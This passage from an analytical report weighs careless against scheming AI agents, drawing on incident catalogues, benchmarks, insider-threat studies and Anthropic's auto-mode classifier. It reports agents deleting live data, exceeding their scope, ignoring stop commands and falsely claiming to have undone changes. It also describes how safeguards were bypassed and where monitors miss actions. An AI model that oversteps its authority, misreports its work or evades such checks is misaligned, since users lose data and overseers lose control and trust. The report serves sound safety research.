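The other models are harder to classify. The researchers took 208 harmful sessions, went back to the first harmful step in each, made small edits to what the model had read, and had the same model choose again five times for each edit. In 118 sessions, at least one edit cut the harm by half or more. The most common causes were that the task had asked for the harmful step (63 sessions) and that the agent had never seen the hazard (53), with some overlap.

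In another 42 sessions, 37 of them with Gemini 3.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent went ahead even with the warning directly in front of it. Correcting a false belief didn't help, so these weren't honest mistakes in the strict sense. The agents look more like MITRE's negligent employees, who know about a danger and don't act on it, than like saboteurs with something to gain from the damage.

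Only 14 of the 208 sessions were rare slips, in which the model usually chose safely when it got another chance. Most agents would repeat their mistake in the same situation, so a firm can find many of these mistakes by testing an agent before giving it real access.

Careless agents are also unreliable at reporting hazards and harm, even though they have nothing to hide. A language model reviewed 164 harmful sessions by two of the models and found that in 64 of them the agent had read evidence of the hazard but never named it before acting. Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message left out or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. Many of these agents had probably not noticed what they had done, but a user who reads only the final message can't distinguish an oversight from a cover-up.

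### How the safeguards performed

Wang and colleagues reran 62 of the reconstructions with safeguards taken from the original reports or from the vendors' later fixes. For 25 of these, they also wrote a version designed to get around the safeguard. The percentages below combine their counts for the five models.

| Safeguard | Harm with the safeguard | Harm in the version designed to get round it |
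|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 13% | 40% (only 15 sessions) |
| Checks on tools, such as lists of permitted actions or spending caps | 4% | 28% |
| Tracking where data came from | 0% | 5% |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0% | Not tested |

The checks on tools matter most for choosing whether to design for carelessness or scheming. They let through seven times as much harm once somebody had found another way to carry out the same action. A careless agent that has mistaken its target won't look for another way. However, the tests include incidents with and without attackers, so they don't give a separate figure for careless harm.

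The perfect score for confirmation probably overstates how well it would work in practice, because the simulated user approved only what the task required, and a busy person might approve almost anything. Confirmation can also reduce the share of tasks a model completes. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with confirmation and 94 of 234 (40%) without any safeguard, although the other four models completed a larger share with confirmation than without.

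### A second catalogue with a lower share

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) catalogues 487 events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. It classes 92 of these as safety failures, meaning that no adversary triggered them, and 87 of the 92 did real harm. Another 110 were attacks or attempted attacks in the wild, of which 92 did real harm. The remaining 285 are mostly weaknesses that researchers reported or demonstrated, and only five of those did real harm.

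By this count, 47% of the events that did real harm had no adversary. Some of these did not involve language models, because the registry also includes 44 events involving robots, vehicles and other autonomous machines. Of the 81 harmful events in which a generative AI system took the harmful action itself, 34 (42%) had no adversary.

That is half of ROGUE-AI's 86%, and differences in scope probably explain most of the gap. Wang and colleagues exclude agents that did what a malicious owner wanted, and they count ten attack campaigns from threat reports separately from the 72 incidents in the wild. Their data also starts in 2025, which gives more weight to the recent surge in accidents. Kumar and colleagues search security advisories and threat intelligence, where attacks are most likely to appear, and they disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

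The attacks in both catalogues are irrelevant to comparing careless and scheming models, because the hostile intent is a person's. The remaining cases are accidents, overeager behaviour, and some that nobody can classify with confidence.

Kumar and colleagues also compared their registry with InjecAgent, a security benchmark for agents. Its 1,054 cases combine 17 tools that a user might call with 62 attacks, and every case hides an attacker's instruction in a tool's output. InjecAgent's designers set out to measure prompt injection. A high score is not proof of general safety, because an agent could pass every case and still delete the wrong database. This limitation seems to be common. Wang and colleagues cite a review of 40 safety benchmarks for agents, most of which test risks from outside the agent.

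### Incidents that look like scheming

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looked for scheming directly. The researchers searched the social network X for screenshots and shared transcripts of AI systems misbehaving between October 2025 and March 2026. They collected about 3.4 million posts, filtered them with one language model and had another score the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. After removing duplicates, they had 698 incidents that scored 5 or more.

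The label "scheming-related" on these 698 incidents covers much more than scheming. An incident qualifies if the AI acted against the user's wishes or concealed something, whereas scheming requires both. Many of the incidents would therefore count as overeager in this report. Nearly three-quarters (516) scored 5, the lowest qualifying score, while one scored 8 and none scored 9. In the top-scoring case, an agent submitted code to a widely used software library and, after a volunteer rejected it, published a blog post shaming him, which was manipulative but done in public.

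The ROGUE-AI catalogue appears to include some of the same events, with more innocent explanations. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list an agent that deleted hundreds of emails while ignoring its user's commands to stop. Wang and colleagues describe what seems to be the same case as a memory failure, in which the assistant lost the instruction to only suggest deletions when it compressed its record of a long conversation. Another agent, which controlled a cryptocurrency fund, sent a stranger tokens worth about $270,000 after he had asked for a tiny fraction of that. One team suspects that he manipulated the agent, while the other attributes the transfer to a mix-up over units.

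Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that the more severe harms in their collection, including deleted databases and a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business, are hard to attribute to strategic scheming. Poor understanding of instructions or a failure to foresee consequences could explain them as well or better. The clearer examples of deception tend to be less destructive. In one, an agent failed to start the more capable model its user had asked for and pretended to be that model for seven hours.

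Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. More capable agents, wider use or a greater readiness to post evidence could each account for the difference, and the study does not establish which did.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, applies a stricter standard in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It lists 44 cases in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that might have fooled the user even on closer inspection. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence. Most of the cases come from METR's own tests and from reports published by AI developers. METR selected the cases for being deliberate, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all harm is deliberate,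 but they do show that some of it is.

Deception also occurs in everyday programming. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) reviewed 16,586 problem reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and confirmed 547 safety failures by coding tools during ordinary tasks. They rated 326 of these high or critical in severity and named deception among the dominant risks, alongside destructive operations and broken constraints. In one case, a developer told an agent to add new code without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, then falsely reported that it had undone the change.

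If the agent knew its report was false, it was concealing the error, and the case counts as scheming. If it wrongly believed it had restored the file, it made two careless errors in a row. An angry user's problem report rarely shows which happened. The share of harm that counts as careless therefore depends partly on how charitably one interprets thousands of false claims that a job is done.

### Intent labels in the AI Incident Database

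The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI of every kind, labels 560 incidents as unintentional, 416 as intentional and 12 as neither. Taken at face value, those numbers would mean that only 57% of AI harm is accidental and suggest that hostile models are common.

But the labels describe whether the harm was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and the goal is often a person's. A fraudster who clones someone's voice to steal money causes an incident labelled intentional, even though the voice generator worked as designed. The database places 283 incidents under malicious actors and misuse, 193 of them fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, an analysis of the database by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides intentional harm into harm by design, misuse of AI and attacks on AI systems. A model that schemes for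 its own goals doesn't fit easily into any of these categories.

In the database, AI systems that pursue their own goals against human wishes belong to a group covering safety failures and limitations, which contains 261 of the 988 incidents. In 253 of those 261, the system wasn't capable or robust enough. At most eight incidents can therefore involve models pursuing their own goals, and those eight also include any incidents from several other subcategories.

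MIT explains on its classification page that a language model assigned these labels from reports that people submit voluntarily. MIT also finds that the share of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share involving fraud and manipulation. The trend is therefore probably due more to people finding new uses for AI than to any change in the models' behaviour.

### What the records leave out

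None of these collections records the sessions in which nothing went wrong. An agent that deletes one database in a thousand sessions and one that deletes one in a million could lead to the same number of news stories, if the second were used a thousand times as often. For this reason, Kumar and colleagues warn against using their registry to estimate failure rates.

The records are also selective. The press is more likely to report a lost database than a week of slightly wrong invoices, and a company can often keep an embarrassing accident private. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared two public repositories that draw on press reports. One had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other had 16, but only six appeared in both. Mistakes that users quietly fix themselves must be missing in far larger numbers, and most of those are presumably careless.

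Even a widely reported incident may be blamed on the wrong cause. In October 2026, news spread that a Swedish reality show had lost its finished season weeks before broadcast. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* blamed an agent with access to the production server. The broadcaster, TV4, denied this (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). TV4 attributes the loss to human error and a failed backup (Prada, 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*) and has postponed the premiere until 2027.

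Errors as basic as this seem uncommon. When Wang and colleagues checked their 253 incidents against more detailed sources, they found only two that the sources contradicted, including the Swedish one. Another 76 needed corrections, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. But the most detailed source is often the company involved, which may have reasons to prefer one explanation. Amazon, for example, blames the outage at its cloud business on misconfigured access controls, not on the agent, which is its own product. Both explanations could be true, since an agent can make a bad decision that tighter controls would have stopped.

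Successful scheming is the most serious omission. A user who finds an empty database knows something went wrong, but an agent that plants a subtle weakness in a program and reports success gives nobody a reason to complain. There are also too few confirmed cases of harmful scheming to usefully estimate, as we can with human insiders, how much malice would have to go unnoticed to match carelessness. METR says routine monitoring could have caught all 44 of its incidents, but that it can't rule out much more severe ones that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

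## Why do agents do damage while trying to help?

Most of the careless harm in the incident records came from agents doing roughly what somebody had asked. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models launched that July, describes a small example. A user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model, to delete three named virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The agent couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, killed the programs running on them and forcibly removed folders of code. It later acknowledged that one of the machines may have held unsaved work, and it stopped when the user objected.

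Several things had to go wrong together. The agent didn't know where the named machines were, and it guessed. It had enough access to delete machines that had nothing to do with the task. The command ran without any check. Changing any one of these would probably have saved the work.

The same combination can destroy a company's data. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at PocketOS, which provided a system that car-rental businesses relied on. The agent was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the live system. The user meant it to stay there, but the instruction did not enforce that limit, and the agent also had access to the live system. It deleted the live database and the backups.

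### Vague instructions

To find out how much vagueness contributes to such harm, Ji and colleagues built UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 routine tasks in running software, such as deleting old files or restarting a service. They based each task on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the behaviour of a real tool. They then wrote 32 versions of each instruction, 2,208 in all, by varying three things:

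- **Intent** (four levels): how clearly the instruction states the action and its setting.
- **Target** (four levels): how precisely it identifies the thing to act on.
- **Blast radius** (two levels): whether it places the action somewhere contained or on a shared or live system.

The files, the tools and the correct action stayed the same across all 32 versions, so differences in behaviour must come from the wording or from chance. The agents ran in isolated containers without asking for approval of each command. A program compared the system before and after each run to check whether the agent had crossed a boundary, meaning it had touched the wrong object or done more than the task required.

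The study's abstract gives the share of runs that crossed a boundary as 55.8% to 67.8%, counting only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, including those that ended in a question or a refusal, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. The table shows both, with the shares of acting runs calculated from the published rates.

| Coding program and model | Agent acted | Crossed a boundary, all runs | Crossed a boundary, when it acted | Asked a question |
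|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83% | 46% | 56% | 2% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 58% | 32% | 56% | 11% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 28% | 58% | 38% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 27% | 56% | 45% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48% | 33% | 68% | 32% |

The models rank differently depending on whether boundary crossings are counted as a share of all runs or only of runs in which the model acted. DeepSeek-v4 had the highest share of all runs, but when it acted, it did no worse than most of the others. Its share of all runs is high because it almost always went ahead without asking. The share of all runs is the right measure of how often a vague request ends badly.

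### One task, several wordings

One of the 69 tasks is to delete a stale branch, a separate line of work on a program's code that nobody needs any more. Suppose the project has three old login branches, and one holds a colleague's unfinished work. The wordings below are illustrative.

| Version | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Everything clear | Delete the merged branch login-fix-2 in the test project. |
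| Vague intent | The merged branch login-fix-2 is still in the test project. Please deal with it. |
| Unclear target | Delete the old login branch in the test project. |
| Wide blast radius | Delete the merged branch login-fix-2 in the project that every team releases from. |

In each case, the user wants the agent to delete only login-fix-2. "Deal with it" could mean deleting the branch or archiving it, but the request concerns only one branch, so a wrong guess does limited damage. "The old login branch" could describe all three branches. An agent might pick the oldest, or delete all three to be thorough, and either could wipe out the colleague's work.

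Results across all 69 tasks follow this pattern. The next table compares each factor's clearest or most contained level with its vaguest or widest. It pools the five configurations, with extra weight on DeepSeek-v4.

| What varied | Agent acted | Safe result, when it acted | Wrong target, when it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent, from clear to vague | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% |
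| Target, from unique to unclear | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% |
| Blast radius, from contained to shared | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% |

The figures for runs in which the agent acted slightly exaggerate the effect of an unclear target, because they leave out the cautious runs that ended in a question. Across all runs, the share that crossed a boundary still rose from about 23% to about 54% when the target was unclear. Even when the target was unique, agents that acted crossed a boundary in about a third of runs, usually by doing more than the task required.

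An unclear target does so much damage because only the user has the missing information. The agent can list the three branches and read their contents without learning which one the user meant. In the logs, agents inferred a plausible target from what they found nearby and then acted on it. Asking would have resolved the ambiguity, and agents did ask more often as the target became less clear, since "Which of these three?" is an easy question. A very vague intent gives an agent less to ask about, and Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 asked in 63% of runs at the third level of vagueness of intent but only 50% at the fourth.

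Cues about blast radius barely restrained the agents. Refusals rose from 0.5% to 1.0% of runs when the action moved to a shared or live system. Ji and colleagues suggest that a wider blast radius signals danger but doesn't reveal a missing fact, so it doesn't prompt the agent to ask a question. The test may also understate the agents' caution. It had only two levels of blast radius, and because the files and tools never changed, an agent that looked around would have found no evidence of greater danger.

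If the result holds in real use, live systems are at particular risk, because agents will guess as readily there as anywhere else. A careful engineer is slower to guess when a mistake would take down the company's website. The expected loss from a mistake is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do, so an agent that guesses equally readily everywhere will incur most of its expected loss where the damage is greatest.

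Agents also overreached most often in tasks on running systems. They exceeded the authorised scope in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic tasks and 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring tasks, compared with at most 37.6% in the other seven groups. This is because many settings on a running system are shared. For example, an agent that shortens how long one service keeps its logs may shorten it for every service. The infrastructure figure is based on only a handful of tasks, so the exact rate is uncertain.

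### The program around the model

The same model can be more cautious in one program than in another. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 32% of runs inside OpenAI's Codex program but in only 11% inside OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a dedicated way to do it.

In *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap with another model. They ran four coding programs with five models each on harmless tasks, for a total of 10,000 runs, and counted a run as overeager if the agent took an unauthorised action, such as reading a sensitive file it didn't need. They found that 19.5% of runs were overeager. For GLM-5, the rate was 8.0% inside Claude Code and 57.2% inside OpenHands, an open-source program. The choice of program accounted for 56% of the variation that the statistical model explained, the choice of model for 21%, and particular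 pairings of program and model for the rest.

In one task, the user asked only for a script to move a database to a new layout. All four pairings shown for this task opened a file of live passwords and copied one into the script, exposing it to anyone who could read the script. They could have referred to the password by name instead. Because the script worked, a benchmark that counts completed tasks would have recorded four successes.

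These rates are higher than ordinary users would see. Qu and colleagues steered their runs towards scenarios that had already caused trouble and added mild pressure to the instructions. They also counted any file the agent added or deleted without being asked, even if the user would have been happy with it, so an agent that habitually leaves notes could look worse than it is.

### Searching for harmless requests that go wrong

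Computer-use agents operate a desktop through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing, so they can do damage well beyond a code project. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched for harmless requests that make these agents cause harm. In one case, a user wanted an account with limited rights, and the agent switched on password login for the whole machine, which made every account easier to attack.

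They define an unintended behaviour as an unsafe one that departs from what the user wanted and arises from a harmless instruction in a harmless setting, with no adversary. It must also be goal-directed. Accidentally clicking Delete instead of Save doesn't count, because better models will probably stop making such errors. The definition includes what Reason calls mistakes but not what he calls slips, so it covers only part of what counts as careless in this report.

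The search started from 66 everyday tasks. For each one, a language model proposed a harm that could plausibly happen during the task and changed the instruction slightly to make that harm more likely. Other models rejected wordings that were unrealistic or openly asked for the harm. An agent then carried out the task. If nothing went wrong, the system revised the wording and tried again, up to ten times. There were 361 altered instructions at the start, and most of those that eventually led to harm needed at least one revision.

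For Claude Haiku 4.5, the search found a harmful outcome for 72.5% of the altered instructions on operating-system tasks and up to 60.8% on tasks involving several applications. The rates for Operator, OpenAI's computer-use agent, were 81.6% and 67.8%. None of the tasks had caused harm in five runs with the original wording, so small changes in phrasing led to the harm. Human reviewers confirmed only 79.5% of the harms they checked, which suggests that the true rates are about a fifth lower.

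Because the search allows up to ten attempts for each instruction, it measures how easily someone can find a dangerous wording, not how often users write one by accident. But a dangerous wording often causes harm with more than one agent. Jones and colleagues took 117 instructions that people had confirmed as harmful and ran each three times on seven other agents. Depending on the agent, between 35% and 54% of the instructions caused harm at least once. Agents repeatedly deleted too much when given vague requests to clean something up, a problem similar to the unclear targets in UnderSpecBench.

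### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An agent may make the same wrong guess every time or a different one on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this by giving a model the same task at least 30 times and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is how much its attempts differ from that average. Incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance, summed over all the tasks:

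incoherence = (sum of variance) ÷ (sum of error)

It runs from 0, when the model makes the same errors every time, to 1, when its errors have no consistent direction.

For coding tasks, each automated test is scored 1 if the agent's code passes and 0 if it fails. If an agent passes a test in 70% of attempts, its average error is 0.3. Its average score of 0.7 is 0.3 short of the target, so bias² is 0.09, and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Incoherence is the variance divided by the average error, or 0.21 ÷ 0.3 = 0.7. For a single test, incoherence always equals the pass rate, so an agent that always fails has an incoherence of 0, and one that fails once in a hundred attempts has an incoherence of 0.99. An agent can therefore have high incoherence and make very few errors.

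Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became less consistent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. Among attempts at the same question, longer ones were also less consistent, though about equally accurate, so the pattern can't be explained by harder questions taking longer alone. Still, confusion may cause long reasoning rather than result from it.

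Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were equally or more inconsistent, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced variance, as theory predicts, but this helps little if an agent's first attempt has already deleted a database.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down.

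The experiments are weak evidence against scheming, because a scheming model would have little reason to fail a science question the same way each time. The measure also needs a known right answer, so it can't reveal a hidden goal. A schemer that sabotaged its work only occasionally would appear incoherent by this measure.

Careless errors aren't always inconsistent either. Only 14 of the 208 harmful sessions that Wang and colleagues replayed were rare slips. Most of the rest would count largely as bias, although the agents were careless and had no wrong goal. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) also rejects the assumption that a vague programming request must produce inconsistent answers. For example, an agent that always takes "the old login branch" to mean the oldest one will make the same mistake every time.

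One critic of the Hot Mess paper objects that incoherence merges three different failures:

- **The agent loses information.** It reads that a database is live, then works for so long that the fact no longer affects what it does.
- **The agent never looks.** It could have discovered the danger with one more command or one question.
- **The agent knows and goes ahead.** It has all the relevant facts and still makes the wrong choice.

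The critic proposes experiments to tell these causes apart. If repeating the fact just before the decision stops the agent, it had lost the information. If an explicit prompt to find out more stops it, it hadn't looked. Any remaining failures are due to the model's judgement. The critic expects very few of these, and expects lost information to explain most of the rise in incoherence with longer reasoning.

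The distinction is useful, but nobody has run these tests on the paper's data. An agent that knows the danger and goes ahead may also do so every time, and then its error is mostly bias and adds little to incoherence. The remainder may not be small either, since the agent ignored an explicit warning in about a fifth of the sessions that Wang and colleagues replayed.

### Whether better models are less careless

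Much of this evidence comes from models that are no longer the best available. The Hot Mess paper tested models that were at the frontier in summer 2025, and four of the five configurations in UnderSpecBench used small models. If carelessness comes mainly from a lack of ability, it should decrease as models improve.

Newer models avoid some of this damage. In some of the incidents that Wang and colleagues reconstructed, only older or weaker models did harm, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 avoided harm in five where at least four of the earlier models had caused it. But its harm rate was 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 18%, so it may not be much safer than the best earlier model, at 15%. In the study of computer-use agents, Claude Opus 4.6 did harm on 80% of the most dangerous operating-system instructions and 70% of those involving several applications, down from 93% and 90%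 for Opus 4.5. Each figure covers only 30 instructions, and people had done only a preliminary check of the Opus 4.6 results.

Other results point the opposite way. GPT-5.6 Sol did more harm in the reconstructed incidents than Luna, a smaller model in the same family. OpenAI also found that Sol exceeds what users intended more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The company took records of its own staff's coding sessions, had each model continue from the same points with simulated tools, and used a monitor to rate the results. Sol more often did things that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. OpenAI says such actions remain rare, and it never saw Sol take one as part of a broader misaligned plan.

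OpenAI attributes the problem partly to the model's eagerness to finish the task and partly to its reading instructions as allowing anything they don't clearly forbid. The company suspects that Sol's greater persistence at high reasoning effort made this worse. A more persistent model completes more tasks because it looks for another way when something blocks it, but it may do the same when the block is there for a good reason.

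Sol did not become clumsier overall. It was only slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at not overwriting users' work, and equally good when the test also required finishing the task. It achieved this without the extra cautionary instructions OpenAI gave earlier models. In simulated ChatGPT conversations, Sol misrepresented completed work about 30% less often. The most plausible reading of this mixed evidence is that honest mistakes become rarer as models improve, but overeager actions can become more common unless developers train against them.

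How much access users grant may matter as much as either trend. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes two user complaints. In one, the agent said it had mistakenly run destructive tests that cleared a database's tables. In the other, a single deletion command erased almost all the files on investor Matt Shumer's Mac while he was using a mode that gives the agent full access to the computer.

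## Does monitoring built for an adversary also catch carelessness?

Someone monitoring an agent can't be sure why it is about to run a destructive command. AI control handles this uncertainty by assuming that the model intends harm. If safeguards built on that assumption work whatever the model's motive, they should also work when the agent means no harm, and a firm that prepares for sabotage would be protected from accidents without extra work.

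### The argument from the worst case

If a safeguard keeps harm below some level even when a capable model does everything it can to defeat it, then a careless model that isn't trying to defeat it should do no more harm than that.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on this reasoning. It outlines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for an AI system that does research. The paper accepts that the system will get a small share of its answers wrong. Because nobody can tell which answers those will be or what they will lead to, the paper treats every error as if the system had chosen it to do as much harm as possible. If the outcome is still acceptable, the argument holds whether the errors are deliberate or accidental.

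In symbols, let B be the set of behaviours that a safeguard's designers allowed for, and H(b) the expected harm from an agent that behaves in way b. The designers try to show that

H(b) ≤ h for every b in B

where h is the most harm they are willing to accept. A careless agent then does at most h, provided its behaviour belongs to B.

The safety case assumes a maximum error rate, so it may not cover a careless model that makes errors more often than that. For example, a monitor might miss 20% of sabotage attempts but only 5% of careless actions. If a saboteur makes one attempt in a year and a careless agent makes 50 errors, the monitor would miss an average of 0.2 acts of sabotage and 2.5 errors.

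Carelessness may also be missing from B because nobody tried it. A red team, the people who play the adversary in a test, picks a goal such as stealing data and looks for the best way to reach it. It has no reason to imitate a mistake, such as deleting a database in the belief that it is a copy. Safety benchmarks for agents often have the same gap, according to *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026).

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats mistakes as a separate risk, in which the AI system doesn't know that its outputs will cause harm. The company expects standard safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones, because there is no adversary. It recommends more capable models, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, shields that verify each action, and gradual release. Its strategy concentrates on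 misuse and misalignment.

Even if carelessness is easier to deal with than scheming, it may need different tools. Realistic testing, for instance, works much better for careless agents than for scheming ones.

### Access limits and signs of intent

The worst-case argument holds best for hard limits on access. If an agent's password only lets it read a database, the agent can't delete that database, either by mistake or on purpose. Even a limit that can be bypassed may stop most careless harm, since an agent that has simply picked the wrong target won't look for a way around the limit.

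But a limit can't help when the job requires the dangerous power. An agent that clears out old databases needs permission to delete databases, so something else has to distinguish which ones it should delete. If a monitor does this, its success depends on what it looks for.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can search it for plans to deceive or sabotage. In the invented case of the two firms, the careless agent's reasoning would contain a plan to remove a test copy, which is what its user wanted. Anthropic calls overeager behaviour tricky to catch because there is no hostile reasoning and the action looks like sensible problem-solving taken too far. A monitor that looks for concealment can miss carelessness too, because a careless agent has nothing to conceal.

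The reasoning would still be useful to a monitor that checked whether the agent's beliefs were true. The monitor would need information about which database is live, and an ability to recognise malice would not provide it.

### Warning signs in people

Security teams have long looked for signs that an employee means harm. The *Insider Threat Study*, by the U.S. Secret Service and CERT, examined 49 cases of sabotage by insiders between 1996 and 2002, in sectors such as telecoms, government and banking. In 92% of cases, a specific event, most often dismissal, triggered the insider's actions. About 85% of the insiders held a grievance, 80% had already behaved in ways that worried someone, such as arriving late or arguing with colleagues, and 62% had planned the attack. Yet the planning was noticeable in only 37% of cases, and most organisations discovered the attack when a system malfunctioned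 or went down.

These percentages probably overstate how much warning saboteurs give. The researchers found their cases in press reports, court records and Secret Service files, and caution that other cases may differ. An employee who threatened the boss is easier to identify afterwards than one who kept quiet. The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show how many employees with a grievance never sabotaged anything.

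An employee can pick the wrong David from a list of contacts without any grievance or plan, using only the access she uses every day. The signs that she is about to make this kind of error are mostly in her surroundings, such as two similar names or a form that autofills. Lateness and poor work may suggest resentment, but they could also mean that an employee is exhausted and about to make a mistake. A manager who is looking for resentment may misread them.

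*Developing Visualisations to Enhance an Insider Threat Product* (2021) describes two main methods used by behaviour analytics software: matching people's computer activity to known patterns of misuse, and finding departures from normal activity. Rules against known misuse often catch carelessness too. For example, a rule against emailing the customer list to a private address catches an employee who wants to work from home as well as one who wants to sell the list. Unusual activity is a less reliable sign of error.

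The best-documented trial of such software is reported in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, by Senator, Goldberg and colleagues. It used real records from about 5,500 employees at an unnamed organisation, each of whom generated around 1,000 recorded actions a day. A separate team led by CERT added invented malicious activity, modelled on known cases, to some of the records. The researchers then used their software to look for it without being told where it was.

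They ranked the records well. The best AUC was 0.979, meaning that a randomly chosen day of planted activity by one user got a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary day 97.9% of the time. Planted activity was up to 65 times as common among the 50 highest-scoring days as in the full data. But it made up only about 0.08% of the full data, so at most two or three of those 50 days contained planted activity.

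The trial can't show how well the detectors caught carelessness. Senator and colleagues treated all the employees' real activity as legitimate, reasoning that malicious insiders are rare. Careless ones are more common, and in two months some of the 5,500 employees must have sent a file to the wrong person. The trial counted any such error as normal, so a detector that flagged it would have scored worse.

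The researchers included a careless user among the six patterns they looked for. Their detector for this pattern compared the programs a person ran with the ones that person usually ran and with those run by colleagues in similar jobs. The saboteur pattern relied more on which files the person opened. The researchers report no separate success rate for the careless pattern.

Comparing each day with the same person's other days gave the best results across all the patterns. This is a good way to expose an employee who suddenly starts copying files, but it would tend to hide a bad habit. Someone who takes the customer list home on a memory stick every Friday looks normal. An agent that makes the same mistake every time would also look normal, and most of the careless agents in the reconstructed incidents repeated their mistakes.

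More trials on real staff would help, but they are hard to arrange. *Image-based Insider Threat Detection via Geometric Transformation* (2021) explains that researchers struggle to get real insider data because organisations protect their employees' privacy and their own reputation.

### How auto mode checks an action

Anthropic's auto mode, which the company described in March 2026, monitors its coding agent with carelessness chiefly in mind. Anthropic tuned it to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had real examples of both. When the agent proposes an action, auto mode works as follows:

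1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching code, go ahead at once. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed in advance.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review them through version control, a system that keeps earlier versions.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier. This is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools.
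4. The classifier gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
5. If the answer is to block, the classifier considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step. It compares the action with more than 20 rules, such as one against mass deletion of cloud storage, then with a short list of exceptions, and then decides whether the user authorised it.
6. If the classifier still objects, auto mode blocks the action and tells the agent why, so that the agent can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

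The classifier treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" doesn't permit the agent to delete a batch of them. The classifier doesn't have to determine whether the agent is hostile.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because an agent could use them to mislead the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved a deletion. An agent that sincerely believes it has permission can be as misleading as one that is lying, and this precaution against manipulation also helped with carelessness. The classifier did worse on real overeager actions when Anthropic let it read the agent's messages and the tool output. The company suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and contains less of the agent's own view of events.

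But withholding the tool output can hide careless mistakes from the classifier. If the agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. In the deletion example, the fact that the database was live might well appear only in tool output, in which case the classifier would lack the one piece of evidence that reveals the mistake.

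Anthropic has since restored some of this evidence in a form that doesn't depend on the agent's account. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), the classifier now receives the current state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved work, and information about whether the destination is public before the agent uploads code. These changes resulted from a test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

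This somewhat supports the worst-case argument, because facts that help the classifier recognise an attack should also help it recognise an honest mistake. The August article doesn't report whether auto mode now misses fewer overeager actions.

### What auto mode missed

The March results come from three sets of actions. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions the classifier let through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones it blocked.

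| Test set | Measure | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from sessions by Anthropic's staff | False-alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data thefts | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

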